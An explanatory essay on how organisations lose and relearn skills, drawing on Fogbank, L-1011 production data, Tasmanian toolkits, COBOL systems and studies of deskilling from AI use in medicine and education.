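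The NNSA recognised the danger at the outset and made a sensible plan to open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look into a substitute material. GAO found that the agency carried out none of the three properly. The factory opened about a year late. The agency moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes in 2003, then restored some of it in 2004. It dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having done so before, and because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests.

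In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to rescue the schedule, and the first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008 instead of September 2007. The extra cost was $69 million:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby | $24 million |

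The standby bill included keeping the assembly technicians in practice, so that the programme would not lose their skill as well while it waited.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the same audit as evidence that bad planning did at least as much harm as the loss of trained staff, though commentators often blame forgetting alone. The dates support the Center's reading. GAO notes that the factory's one-year delay matches the programme's almost exactly. The first finished warhead came roughly two and a half years after the factory opened, close to the two years the agency had originally allowed for relearning. A better-run project might have restored the skill nearly on time.

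The loss of Fogbank was never close to irreversible. The $69 million was about 2% of the W76 programme's estimated cost. The Navy could also wait, because its old warheads still worked, although it had to replace some ageing parts. A hospital that needed to relearn how to read scans could not wait like this, because patients would be waiting for results from the first day.

### How fast a workforce forgets

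Factories that make the same product for years provide better evidence than a single material that caused problems. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studies the L-1011, an airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the labour hours for each plane. The hours fell at first as the workforce gained experience, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours rose again, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain.

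Benkard's explanation is *organisational forgetting*, the loss over time of what a firm has learned from production. Production of the L-1011 swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Lockheed laid workers off in the bad years and often could not get the same people back. A seniority rule made this worse, since filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs that were new to them. In the model, experience (*E*) changes each month according to

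E(this month) = 0.96 × E(last month) + planes built last month

and the labour needed for a plane is proportional to E^−0.63. The 0.96 means that 4% of the firm's experience disappears every month. Over a year without production 0.96 multiplies itself twelve times, which leaves 61%, a yearly loss of 39%.

If Lockheed had stopped production for a year just after the plane that took the least labour, the next one would have needed about 308,000 hours instead of 226,000, or 1.36 (0.61^−0.63) times as much. Recovery would also have been slow. Under the equation, if a factory has built planes at a steady rate for many years, stops for one year and then resumes at the old rate, its labour per plane is still 19% above normal a year after the restart and takes more than three years to get within 5%.

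Other estimates of forgetting vary widely. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied the US shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, reports the physicist César Hidalgo's summary of this research, which puts their estimate at 15% to 25% a month and a later one by Peter Thompson at 3% to 6%. Thompson himself, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), found that the rate "may well be zero" after he used records from the US National Archives to allow for changes in what the yards were building.

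The table applies each rate to a one-year pause. It uses Benkard's aircraft exponent throughout, so that only the speed of forgetting varies.

| Monthly loss | Estimate | Experience left after a year | Labour for the next unit, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Argote and colleagues, high | 3% | 8.8 times |
| 15% | Argote and colleagues, low | 14% | 3.4 times |
| 6% | Hidalgo's figure for Thompson, high | 48% | 1.6 times |
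| 4% | Benkard | 61% | 1.36 times |
| 3% | Hidalgo's figure for Thompson, low | 69% | 1.26 times |
| 0% | Thompson, lower limit | 100% | No change |

The top row cannot be right for aircraft. The first L-1011 took only about six times as much labour as the most efficient one, so a factory that lost skill this fast would end up needing more labour per plane than one that had never built a plane.

Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes work by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski that casts doubt on even the 4% figure. Two of the three had analysed aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor. When they added strikes and parts shortages to the model, they found that forgetting played a much smaller role, although they had to estimate the shortages indirectly for the L-1011. They also found that costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes, then soon returned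 to normal.

A strike is an easier test than layoffs or retirements, however, because most of the workers come back and the managers never leave. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) separated the effect of staff turnover from that of individuals' fading skills by following individual paramedics at ambulance companies in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Turnover contributed twice as much to the companies' forgetting. If the same holds for the hospital in the example, the four retirements matter more than the fading skills of the six doctors who stay, and refresher courses for those six would address only the smaller part of the problem.

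Experience also transfers only partly to similar work. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, built in the same plants by the same workforce. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience carried over, so the first of the new planes needed about 25% more labour than another of the old type would have. A country that relies on people from a related profession to step in should expect some loss of experience too, though the size will differ.

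### How many learners a skill needs

Aircraft workers can forget skills within months. Over much longer periods, a group may lose a skill that someone practises in every generation if too few people learn it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had a few thousand inhabitants, who used much simpler tools than people on the mainland. Excavations show that earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,000 years ago.

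In Henrich's model every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most of them fall short, but now and then someone does better than the teacher, by luck or by experiment, and the next generation copies that person. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far the typical learner falls short, β is how much learners vary, *N* is the number of learners, and ln is the natural logarithm. A large group is more likely to contain somebody who surpasses the teacher. The group keeps the skill only if *N* is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). With α/β at 7, that is about 620 learners. With α/β at 8, for a skill that is harder to copy, it is about 1,670. When the sea cut the Tasmanians off from most of the people they could have learned from, on this account, their numbers became too small for the most difficult skills but remained large enough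 for the simpler ones.

Archaeologists have offered other explanations. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanian toolkit suited the island's conditions, so its simplicity need not be a sign of loss. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals, shellfish and wallabies gave more food for the effort, and may have needed fewer bone tools for sewing skins once the climate had warmed. Mainlanders may have invented some of the other supposedly lost tools only after Tasmania was separated from the mainland.

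The mathematical model linking population size to skill is also disputed. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, found that the link holds only under implausible conditions. In particular, the model requires learners to find and copy the most skilled person in the whole population. Where children learn mainly from their parents, as they do in many small societies, a larger population makes little difference. However, when Derex and colleagues (2013) had volunteers learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, larger groups were better at preserving the more complex task. That experiment supports the mechanism, but it cannot settle what happened in Tasmania.

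The objection about parents is weaker for a modern profession, whose trainees can learn from recorded lectures and visit the best hospitals. But nobody has measured α and β for reading scans or any comparable skill, so we cannot use the formula to calculate how many trainees a country needs. More usefully, it suggests that harder skills need more learners, so a shrinking profession may lose its most difficult procedures while its members still do routine work well.

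### A skill that people brought back

Polynesians settled the Pacific by crossing open ocean without instruments, but by the middle of the twentieth century nobody in Hawaii still practised this skill. Many scholars doubted that such voyages had ever been deliberate. In 1973 enthusiasts founded the Polynesian Voyaging Society to test whether they could have been, and built a double-hulled canoe called *Hōkūleʻa*. In 1976 it sailed some 4,000 kilometres from Hawaii to Tahiti in about a month.

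The navigator was Mau Piailug, from the small island of Satawal in Micronesia, where a few people had kept a related tradition alive. Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian, later studied with Piailug and also worked out the movements of the stars in a Honolulu planetarium. In 1980, seven years after the society's founding, Thompson navigated the canoe to Tahiti and back without instruments, restoring a skill that Hawaiians had lost for centuries.

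The revival of Hawaiian navigation depended on a living expert from somewhere else, much as the hospital could borrow doctors from another that still trained people to work without AI. It also drew on modern astronomy, so the restored method worked but may not have been the one Hawaiians originally used. The difference may not matter to someone who needs to get to Tahiti or have a scan read.

Keeping a skill in use is easier than restoring it. Kingcnut mentions the Ise shrine in Japan, which carpenters rebuild every 20 years, partly to pass building techniques from one generation to the next. The interval is short enough that an apprentice at one rebuilding can help lead the next.

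### What people could have seen in advance

By 2000, nobody had made Fogbank, a material used in US nuclear warheads, in quantity for years. Almost nobody who had made it still worked at the plant, they had trained no apprentices, and the records were thin. The US nuclear weapons agency identified these warning signs and rated Fogbank among the programme's highest risks, but still gave up the substitute material. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

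These signs showed that the skill was probably gone, but not how hard it would be to restore. People learned that the material needed the impurity only when they tried to make it. A dispute over safety rules also emerged only then, and it ended with the contractor having to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. The factory was also the first new manufacturing building at its site in 30 years, so the people building it were out of practice too. An organisation that resumes old work may find that the rules, the suppliers and the supporting trades have all changed.

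Lockheed's loss of experience was hardest to see while production was low. Labour hours per plane reached their second peak in 1980, when output was recovering and the company most needed that experience. A manager who checked costs only during the slump would have underestimated the loss.

A small trial can reveal some of these problems early. Work in the Fogbank pilot plant showed that certain techniques strongly affected quality, so the agency changed its methods. GAO criticized the agency for doing too little of this pilot work before the factory opened.

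The date of last production is a good indicator of skill loss for crafts that have stopped altogether, but it is no use for a skill like programming in COBOL, an old computer language, because COBOL programs stay in daily use while the people who understand them retire. Dependence on AI could look similar, with a hospital still delivering scan results on time as fewer of its staff can read scans without AI. In that case, the date to record would be the last time somebody did the work unaided.

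### The losses that people remember

All these cases come from a biased sample. People remember a lost skill if they later needed it and had trouble getting it back. When a factory restarts an old process without trouble, no auditor writes about it, and nobody has missed most abandoned crafts. Fogbank is famous because relearning it went wrong, so it makes relearning look harder than it usually is.

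Another bias works in the opposite direction. Recovery times exist only for skills that somebody thought worth recovering and could pay to try to recover. The US government could spend whatever it took on a warhead. Other skills have no recorded recovery time because people gave up over the likely cost or never noticed the loss. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the average recovery time in the famous cases can't be used as a forecast.

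A better study would list every production line that closed in a given decade and follow all of them, including those that nobody tried to reopen. The closest example in these records is the NNSA's refurbishment programme. GAO covers the first three warhead types that the agency refurbished, so it did not pick them because of the trouble with Fogbank. The W87 refurbishment ran about two years late and more than $300 million over its original cost, partly because the agency was restarting an atrophied production complex. For the B61, the agency needed a plastic it no longer made, failed to produce a substitute, and met its schedule by salvaging the old plastic from retired bombs. The W76 refurbishment had the trouble with Fogbank. It is discouraging that all three ran into problems, but they had the same managers, whom GAO blamed each time.

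## What COBOL shows about systems that outlast their experts

COBOL (Common Business Oriented Language) is a programming language from 1959 that handles records, payments and accounts. Its programs have outlasted many of the people who understood them. Banks, insurers and governments still use it, mostly on mainframes, the large central computers that process such records in bulk. The machines are often new. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a review of ageing US federal systems, describes a COBOL system that the IRS, the US tax agency, uses to send notices and show taxpayers the status of their refunds. The system dates from 1973, but its oldest hardware was six months old.

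### Why replacement is hard

A program that pays unemployment benefits contains the rules for who gets how much. Programmers change the code whenever the law changes, and after several decades it may be the only complete record of the rules. Wisconsin's unemployment system had about 8.6 million lines of code in 2020, after 50 years of changes (Navarrete, 2026, *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*). Anyone replacing such a system must first work out what it does. The code seldom includes the reasons it was written that way, which may have been known only to programmers who have since left.

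Other software also relies on the old system. Several important applications at the US Department of Energy exchange data with a personnel system that partly uses COBOL, and payroll depends on it too. There is no safe time to switch the old system off, because people need their benefits every week. An agency can run the old and new systems side by side, but some states had trouble doing that even before the pandemic.

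Learning COBOL is a smaller obstacle than learning a particular system written in it. Planet Mainframe's *COBOL, the incessant number cruncher* mentions a large European bank that teaches the language to staff in 16 weeks. Defense Department officials told GAO that COBOL programmers are hard to find, and that even those they find have a lot to learn before they can work on the department's system.

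### The numbers that people repeat

Estimates of how much COBOL is in use have long been doubtful. *Remember Cobol?* (Wilkinson, 2001) reported a figure from the research firm Gartner of 200 billion lines in 2000, growing by 5 billion a year. In *5,000,000,000 per Year* (Bray, 2004), a software executive who also cited Gartner gave a figure of 220 billion. The Stack notes that Reuters gave 220 billion again in 2017. At 5 billion new lines a year, the total would by then have been about 285 billion, so Reuters was probably repeating an old number.

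Cobsolete, a blog critical of COBOL, traces the early totals for COBOL code to a 1995 Gartner forecast that fixing the year 2000 bug would cost $300 billion, at a dollar a line. According to the blog, other people took that to mean 300 billion lines of code and assigned 50% to 60% of them to COBOL. Sixty percent would be 180 billion lines, which is the total a Gartner research director gave in 2001. But the director's statement also undermines the blog's claim that Gartner had no further part in the numbers.

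Two surveys from around 2021 produced estimates of how much COBOL exists that differ by a factor of more than three. TechChannel's *COBOL Survey Results Prove Pervasiveness, Value and a Bright Future* gives 250 billion lines, while Mortimer and Airey (2024), in *How much COBOL is really out there?*, give 775 to 850 billion. The larger figure comes from an open survey for Micro Focus, a company that sells COBOL tools, and the researchers weighted the answers with the company's estimates of market size. In the TechChannel survey, about 7% of financial firms had more than a billion lines each and over 15% had less than a million. A total based on such a sample depends heavily on how many of the largest users reply.

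The figures for transactions are also unreliable. Cobsolete attributes the claim that COBOL handles 95% of card withdrawals to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users, which could not have represented everyone who processes cards. The figure of "30 billion COBOL transactions a day" began as an IBM figure for CICS, a mainframe program that manages transactions for software written in several languages. Computerworld attributed it to IBM in 2002, and Planet Mainframe's *CICS at 55* (2025) still gives 30 billion as the current figure. TechTarget's *CICS (Customer Information Control System)* attributes a figure of 100 billion to IBM.

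Counts of named systems are more reliable. Navarrete checked every state's unemployment system and found that 28 of the 50 used COBOL in 2020. Eight of the 11 federal systems that GAO considered most in need of replacement in 2025 used outdated languages, though not always COBOL.

### Who still maintains it

People have been predicting a shortage of COBOL programmers for at least 25 years. Wilkinson's article cites a Gartner estimate that North America had 90,000 of them in 2000 and was losing 13% a year to retirement and death. At that rate, fewer than 3,000 would have been left by 2025. The software company Devsu says the United States has 24,000, with an average age of 58. Devsu gives no source, but if its figure is roughly right, the workforce has shrunk much more slowly than Gartner expected.

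Newcomers may have replaced many of those who retired. TechChannel (2025) reports on a survey by BMC, a seller of mainframe software, which found that 47% of mainframe workers were 50 or older in 2018 and that the move to a younger workforce was nearly complete by 2025. The survey covers all mainframe jobs, not only COBOL programming, and leaves out organisations that gave up their mainframes, perhaps because they could not find staff.

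Average figures can look healthy even when a particular system is in trouble. The Defense Department pays its contractors through a system from 1964, and the developers and technical experts who maintain it are over 60 on average. GAO (2019) reported that agencies sometimes paid a premium for COBOL skills and that the Social Security Administration had to rehire retired employees.

Many universities had cut back or dropped COBOL by 2001, so employers had to do more of the training. In TechChannel's earlier survey, only about 10% of government respondents planned to train their own staff, while about half hoped to find contractors or experienced recruits. Government respondents were also the most likely not to know whether they faced a shortage, at 37.5%.

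### Missed replacement dates

The 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list cost about $754 million a year to run. Three of them show how replacement dates slip:

| System | Earlier target | Target in early 2025 | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract payments | 2002 | None | Technical difficulty, then lack of funding |
| Control of dams and power plants | 2020 | 2027 | The contractor failed to deliver |
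| Indian Health Service records | 2030 | 2035 | Availability of funding |

By February 2025, agencies had replaced only three of the ten worst systems on GAO's 2019 list, and 28 of the 65 on a longer list. GAO picked these systems because they were in poor shape, so they make replacement look harder than it usually is.

The Defense Department's budget helps explain why it kept putting off the work. Officials expect a replacement to cost $60 million to $90 million and save $870,000 to $2.6 million a year, so the savings alone would take 23 to 103 years to cover the cost. The stronger reason to replace the system is the risk that nobody will be able to maintain it, which does not appear in the annual accounts.

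Waiting can also make an old system harder to replace. GAO found in 2018 that the IRS was short of people who knew its old programming languages, and that the shortage endangered the existing tax systems and delayed work on a new one. An organisation needs experts in the old system to build the new one, so it should start before they retire.

This evidence doesn't show that the Defense Department's dependence is irreversible, since the department could afford $90 million if it made the system a priority. Australia's Commonwealth Bank replaced its core system in five years for about US$750 million, according to Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down*, and 22 US states had moved their unemployment systems off COBOL by 2020.

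### The unemployment claims of 2020

When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, millions of Americans applied for unemployment benefits, and weekly new claims stayed above the previous record of 695,000 for the rest of the year. BetaNews' *Legacy systems harder to maintain due to skills shortage* (2021) describes a software vendor's report that New Jersey's governor appealed publicly for COBOL programmers after the surge crashed the state's mainframes. Navarrete reports that some programmers came out of retirement to help, but several states still had too few.

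The old systems also constrained national policy. Many policymakers wanted to raise benefits to a larger share of each person's former wage, but reprogramming the state systems would have taken too long. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, which gave most recipients more than they had earned at work.

Navarrete estimated the economic cost by comparing card spending in the 28 COBOL states with the other 22, before and after the emergency began. Spending fell by 4.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states. These states leaned Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about the virus, so some of the gap was unrelated to benefits. Adjusting for the 2016 Republican vote share reduced the difference to 2.8 points, and further adjustments left it between 2.4 and 2.8.

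Navarrete puts the loss at at least $40 billion. *COBOL and Our Government* (2021) quotes a 2021 draft that put it at $181 billion. The newer $40 billion figure counts only four months and leaves out spending that people rarely put on cards, so the two are not directly comparable. The gap between them is still a reason to trust the percentage more than the dollar amount.

Some people blame the failures on poor websites and years of underfunding instead of COBOL. Navarrete's method cannot separate these causes because it uses COBOL as a marker for unmodernised state systems, which often had worse websites too. Websites crashed in many states, and from June to December the average state paid about 19% of new claims more than 70 days late. COBOL was associated with only about two extra percentage points of late claims. The study is therefore evidence that neglecting systems does harm, but it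 cannot show that more COBOL programmers would have prevented that harm.

Before the pandemic, the COBOL states paid a smaller share of claims late than the others, so their everyday performance made them look safer. Their weakness appeared only when claims surged and the rules changed at the same time. Wisconsin then had to expand the team that handled rejected claims from 16 people to 140.

### Can AI replace the missing experts?

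AI can translate old code into a modern language or explain it to the people who maintain it. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (2025) reported that the Social Security Administration planned an AI-assisted upgrade of its COBOL, which it expected to take three years and cost about $1 billion. The Defense Department has begun a trial of automated translation for its contract system, but had no completion date when GAO reported in July 2025.

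These are plans and trials, so they do not show how well a translated system works. CIO Dive reports that engineers are using AI assistants to modernise old applications, which helps keep mainframes in service. It also cites a survey by Kyndryl, a technology services company, in which more than four in five organisations had put language models on their mainframes or planned to. Widespread use does not show that the systems have become easier to change. Better evidence would be an organisation's own records of how long the same kind of change took before and after it used AI, how many faults followed, and whether it ever switched off the old system.

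Even a perfect translation may not restore human understanding. Suppose a benefits program takes $12 off certain claims and nobody remembers why. An AI system could reproduce the deduction exactly in a modern language, but the agency would still not know whether it was a legal requirement or a mistake from 1987. An AI system that explained the code might trace the deduction to a particular law, which staff could then look up. The agency regains some of its lost expertise if staff learn the rules this way, but if they ask the AI afresh each time, the agency comes to depend on AI instead of on retired programmers.

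That exchange could still be worth making. An AI system does not retire, and many agencies can use it at once. It could also help staff relearn the old code faster, so an agency could recover from deeper dependence than it can today. But it couldn't help in an emergency caused by its own loss. An agency should therefore have its staff learn the old code while the AI is available, and save the explanations they have checked where they can read them without it.

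### Signs worth measuring

COBOL's history suggests five measurements for any system that an institution cannot easily do without. The second comes from Devsu.

| Sign | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified maintainers | Count the people who have changed the live system in the past year without AI | Counting everyone who knows the language gives too high a number |
| Reliance on one person | Find the share of critical systems that only one person understands | A named deputy may never have done the work |
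| Time to make a routine change | Time the same kind of change each year, from request to completion | Managers may stop asking for difficult changes |
| Code nobody can explain | Pick passages at random, ask staff to predict the effect of a change, then test it | Staff may do well only because AI helped them |
| Failed replacements | Record missed dates and abandoned projects | Lack of money can look like lack of ability |

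Measuring how much of a system's code nobody can explain need not take long. A random sample of 100 passages would give the share to within about 10 percentage points. The test should come before a replacement project, because the people who could have helped may be gone by the time several projects have failed.

The signs can also conflict. The Defense Department has made significant changes to its contract system since 2002 to keep up with new policies, but has repeatedly failed to replace the system. An institution can be good at adjusting a system it has no practical way to leave. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans would benefit from timing how long it takes to send scans to a doctor first.

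### Where the comparison with AI fails

COBOL programmers became scarce largely because younger programmers preferred other languages. An employer can respond with better pay and a training course. But AI can remove the practice through which people learn a skill, so higher pay may attract applicants but none who can do the job without it.

COBOL is also easier to inspect than a large AI model. A trained person can follow a COBOL program's instructions line by line, however tangled they are, but can't read a model's rules that way. An agency can also keep running its own COBOL program for decades, whereas a supplier can withdraw an online AI service overnight.

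A particular AI product may be easier to replace than a COBOL program. Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines of COBOL contain rules that apply only to Wisconsin, so the state could not simply swap in another state's program. A hospital that uses a general AI model may be able to switch to a rival within weeks, unless it has spent years building its own rules and procedures around the first one.

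## Measuring what people can do without AI

The US nuclear weapons agency didn't find out that it could no longer make Fogbank until it needed some. People who rely on AI can switch it off to find out earlier what they can still do without it. A *withdrawal test* measures performance and recovery when AI is removed, whether by plan or by accident. It can cover a whole hospital, but the simplest kind covers individuals doing one task.

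### What a sound test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a year of using AI has made its radiologists worse at reading scans without it. It switches the AI off for a day, and they find 76 of 100 abnormal scans. That number means little without a baseline, because they may also have found 76 before they started using it.

If they found 80 before, the fall of four could still come from harder scans or tired staff. The hospital therefore needs a comparison group of similar radiologists who did not use AI during the year. If that group went from 80 to 83, perhaps because everyone had become used to the test, the estimated effect of the AI is

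(76 − 80) − (83 − 80) = −7

An estimate of what people can do without AI is most trustworthy when access to AI is assigned at random, since people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

The test also has to take place without AI, which is hard to enforce. In a pilot for the coding experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

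Finally, the test needs a follow-up to show whether lost skill returns. A radiologist who finds 76 abnormal scans on the first day without AI might be back at 83 within a week, or might still be at 76 six months later. A hospital whose radiologists recover slowly is much closer to a point of no return than one whose radiologists recover quickly, even if their first-day scores are the same.

### Three findings that sound alike

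Headlines about AI and lost skills mix up three different results.

- A fall during AI use: people who still use AI on most days do worse on the days without it. Their skill may be intact, and they may simply pay less attention because they are used to a machine pointing things out.
- A failure to learn: people who practise a new task with AI end up knowing less than people who practised alone. They have lost nothing, because they never had the skill.
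- Loss of an existing skill: people who could once do the task do it worse after the AI has gone and they have had time to readjust, while similar people who never used AI have not declined.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling, the loss of an existing skill, as simple to remedy in principle, because people can return to the practice that AI displaced. Failure to learn a skill in the first place is harder to remedy because it requires someone who can still teach it. A decline in skill during AI use may take only a few sessions without AI to reverse.

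### The colonoscopy studies

The study most often cited as evidence of deskilling measured a fall in doctors' unaided performance while their clinics were still using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The system was on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is the fall mentioned earlier, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

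The study had a baseline but no comparison group, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics filled the freed appointments from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for how long each doctor spent looking, because the clinics had not recorded it, and they did not know why 37% of patients were examined.

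The study's patients may have changed between the two periods. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% earlier without it. If the AI helped at all, either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had become worse even when using AI. The data fit both explanations, but Budzyń and colleagues favour the second, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

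The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups with unusually high starting rates often move back towards the average regardless of what happens to them, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at the two clinics with the highest starting rates. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the published criticism, adds that two other measures did not fall significantly. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the number of advanced adenomas, which matter most to patients, stayed the same.

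Two other studies found no loss of skill. In one, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed 53 endoscopists for three years at a single centre where half the rooms had AI. In the rooms without it, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others held steady. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so gains from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some loss.

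*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a full withdrawal test. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed colonoscopies before they had AI, then with it, then after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
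|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the decline among the Polish doctors could have been real but temporary, since they were still using AI on other days.

The Norwegian result is weaker evidence than one would expect from 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula gives about 1,370. Their confidence intervals are consistent with a fall of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The others had gained more than a year of experience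 since the first phase, which could have offset a loss of skill. AI never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they had little reason to rely on it.

Together, the three studies make it unlikely that using this kind of AI for a few months causes a large, lasting loss of skill. They cannot rule out a moderate loss. Polyp detection is also a weak test, because the software draws a box on the screen while the doctor still steers, looks and decides. A system that wrote the whole report would take away far more practice.

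### When people learn with AI

Evidence that AI can get in the way of learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to groups. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, in this trial of about 1,000 students, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided.

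Other students in the trial used a tutor version, which teachers had helped set up to give hints instead of answers. Bastani and colleagues reported that it raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm in the exam. Practice scores rose with both versions, so a school that looked only at those scores could not have told which version was harming its students' learning.

Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment at Anthropic with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17%). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need for checking an AI's code. On average, the assisted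 group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

All the participants were new to Trio, so low quiz scores reflected a failure to learn. In the AI group, the four people who had the AI write all their code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These subgroups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, but the pattern matches the school trial. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user than the chat assistant in their study.

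### How small design choices change the answer

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Volunteers worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers used skipping to measure how readily people gave up.

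| | People analysed | Solved: AI group / comparison group | Skipped: AI group / comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap on fractions shrank from 17 points to 6 when the researchers corrected a flaw in how they excluded people. In the first experiment, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the comparison group but only six from the AI group, whose weaker members could get through practice with the AI's help. In the second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a short test given before anyone had AI, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

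The second experiment also shows why it is risky to compare users with non-users. In the AI group, the 37 people who reported not using the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, while those who had used it mainly to get answers solved 65%. This 24-point gap is four times the difference between the randomly assigned groups. It probably overstates the harm from using AI, because the 37 also did better than the comparison group, which had no AI, and so were probably more able or more determined to begin with. A survey that compares heavy AI users with abstainers has the same problem.

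Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and participants got the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI. Some may have skipped these problems out of annoyance at losing the tool. The results show that people who had just had easy help did worse without it, but they don't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next morning.

A comparison group can also reveal harm that a before-and-after test would miss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes during which some could ask an AI for help, then alone again. Each request revealed one object's position but deducted a fraction of a point, and the deduction was larger for some people than for others. Between the two solo tests, people with no AI improved by 1.95 correctly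 placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with the larger penalty and 1.32 for those with the smaller one. Testing only the smaller-penalty group would have shown that they improved, but not that they improved less than people without AI.

The evidence for that difference is weak, since it passes only a lenient statistical test. A more useful finding for forecasters is that performance with AI was a misleading guide to performance without it. When Wu and colleagues predicted the final results from the middle phase, they overestimated the people who had asked for help and underestimated those who had not. After they accounted for how long each person had worked on each puzzle before asking, the number of requests did not predict how much that person improved. A survey of AI use should therefore ask whether people try the task first, as well as how often they turn to AI.

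Longer studies exist, but their comparisons are weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, with lasting declines in entrance exam results. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the difference may come from which students took it up. Still, the result agrees with that of the randomised school trial and covers a much longer period.

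### When AI teaches

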